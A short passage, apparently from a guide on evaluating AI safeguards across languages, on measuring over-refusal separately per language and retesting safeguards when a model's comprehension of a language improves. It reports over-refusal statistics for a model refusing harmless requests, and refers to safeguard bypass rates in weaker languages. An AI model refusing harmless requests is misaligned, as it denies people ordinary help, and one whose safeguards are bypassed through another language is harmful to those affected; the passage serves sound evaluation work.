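Rising over-refusal means that the developer hardened a language by making the model more cautious in general. Over-refusal also needs to be measured separately in each language. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests in Anthropic's consumer app, averaged over seven languages. The rate could be 0.34% in every language, or 0.1% in six of them and about 1.8% in the seventh. The developer should decide before it starts how large an increase it will accept in any one language, so that it isn't tempted to excuse whatever increase it finds.

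A low bypass rate can also rise if the last model was poor at a language and the new one is better. Developers can spot this improvement early with the harmless technical questions that measure comprehension. If a new model answers 70% of them correctly in Yoruba and the last one answered 40%, the developer should test its safeguards in Yoruba again before release, however low the old bypass rate was.
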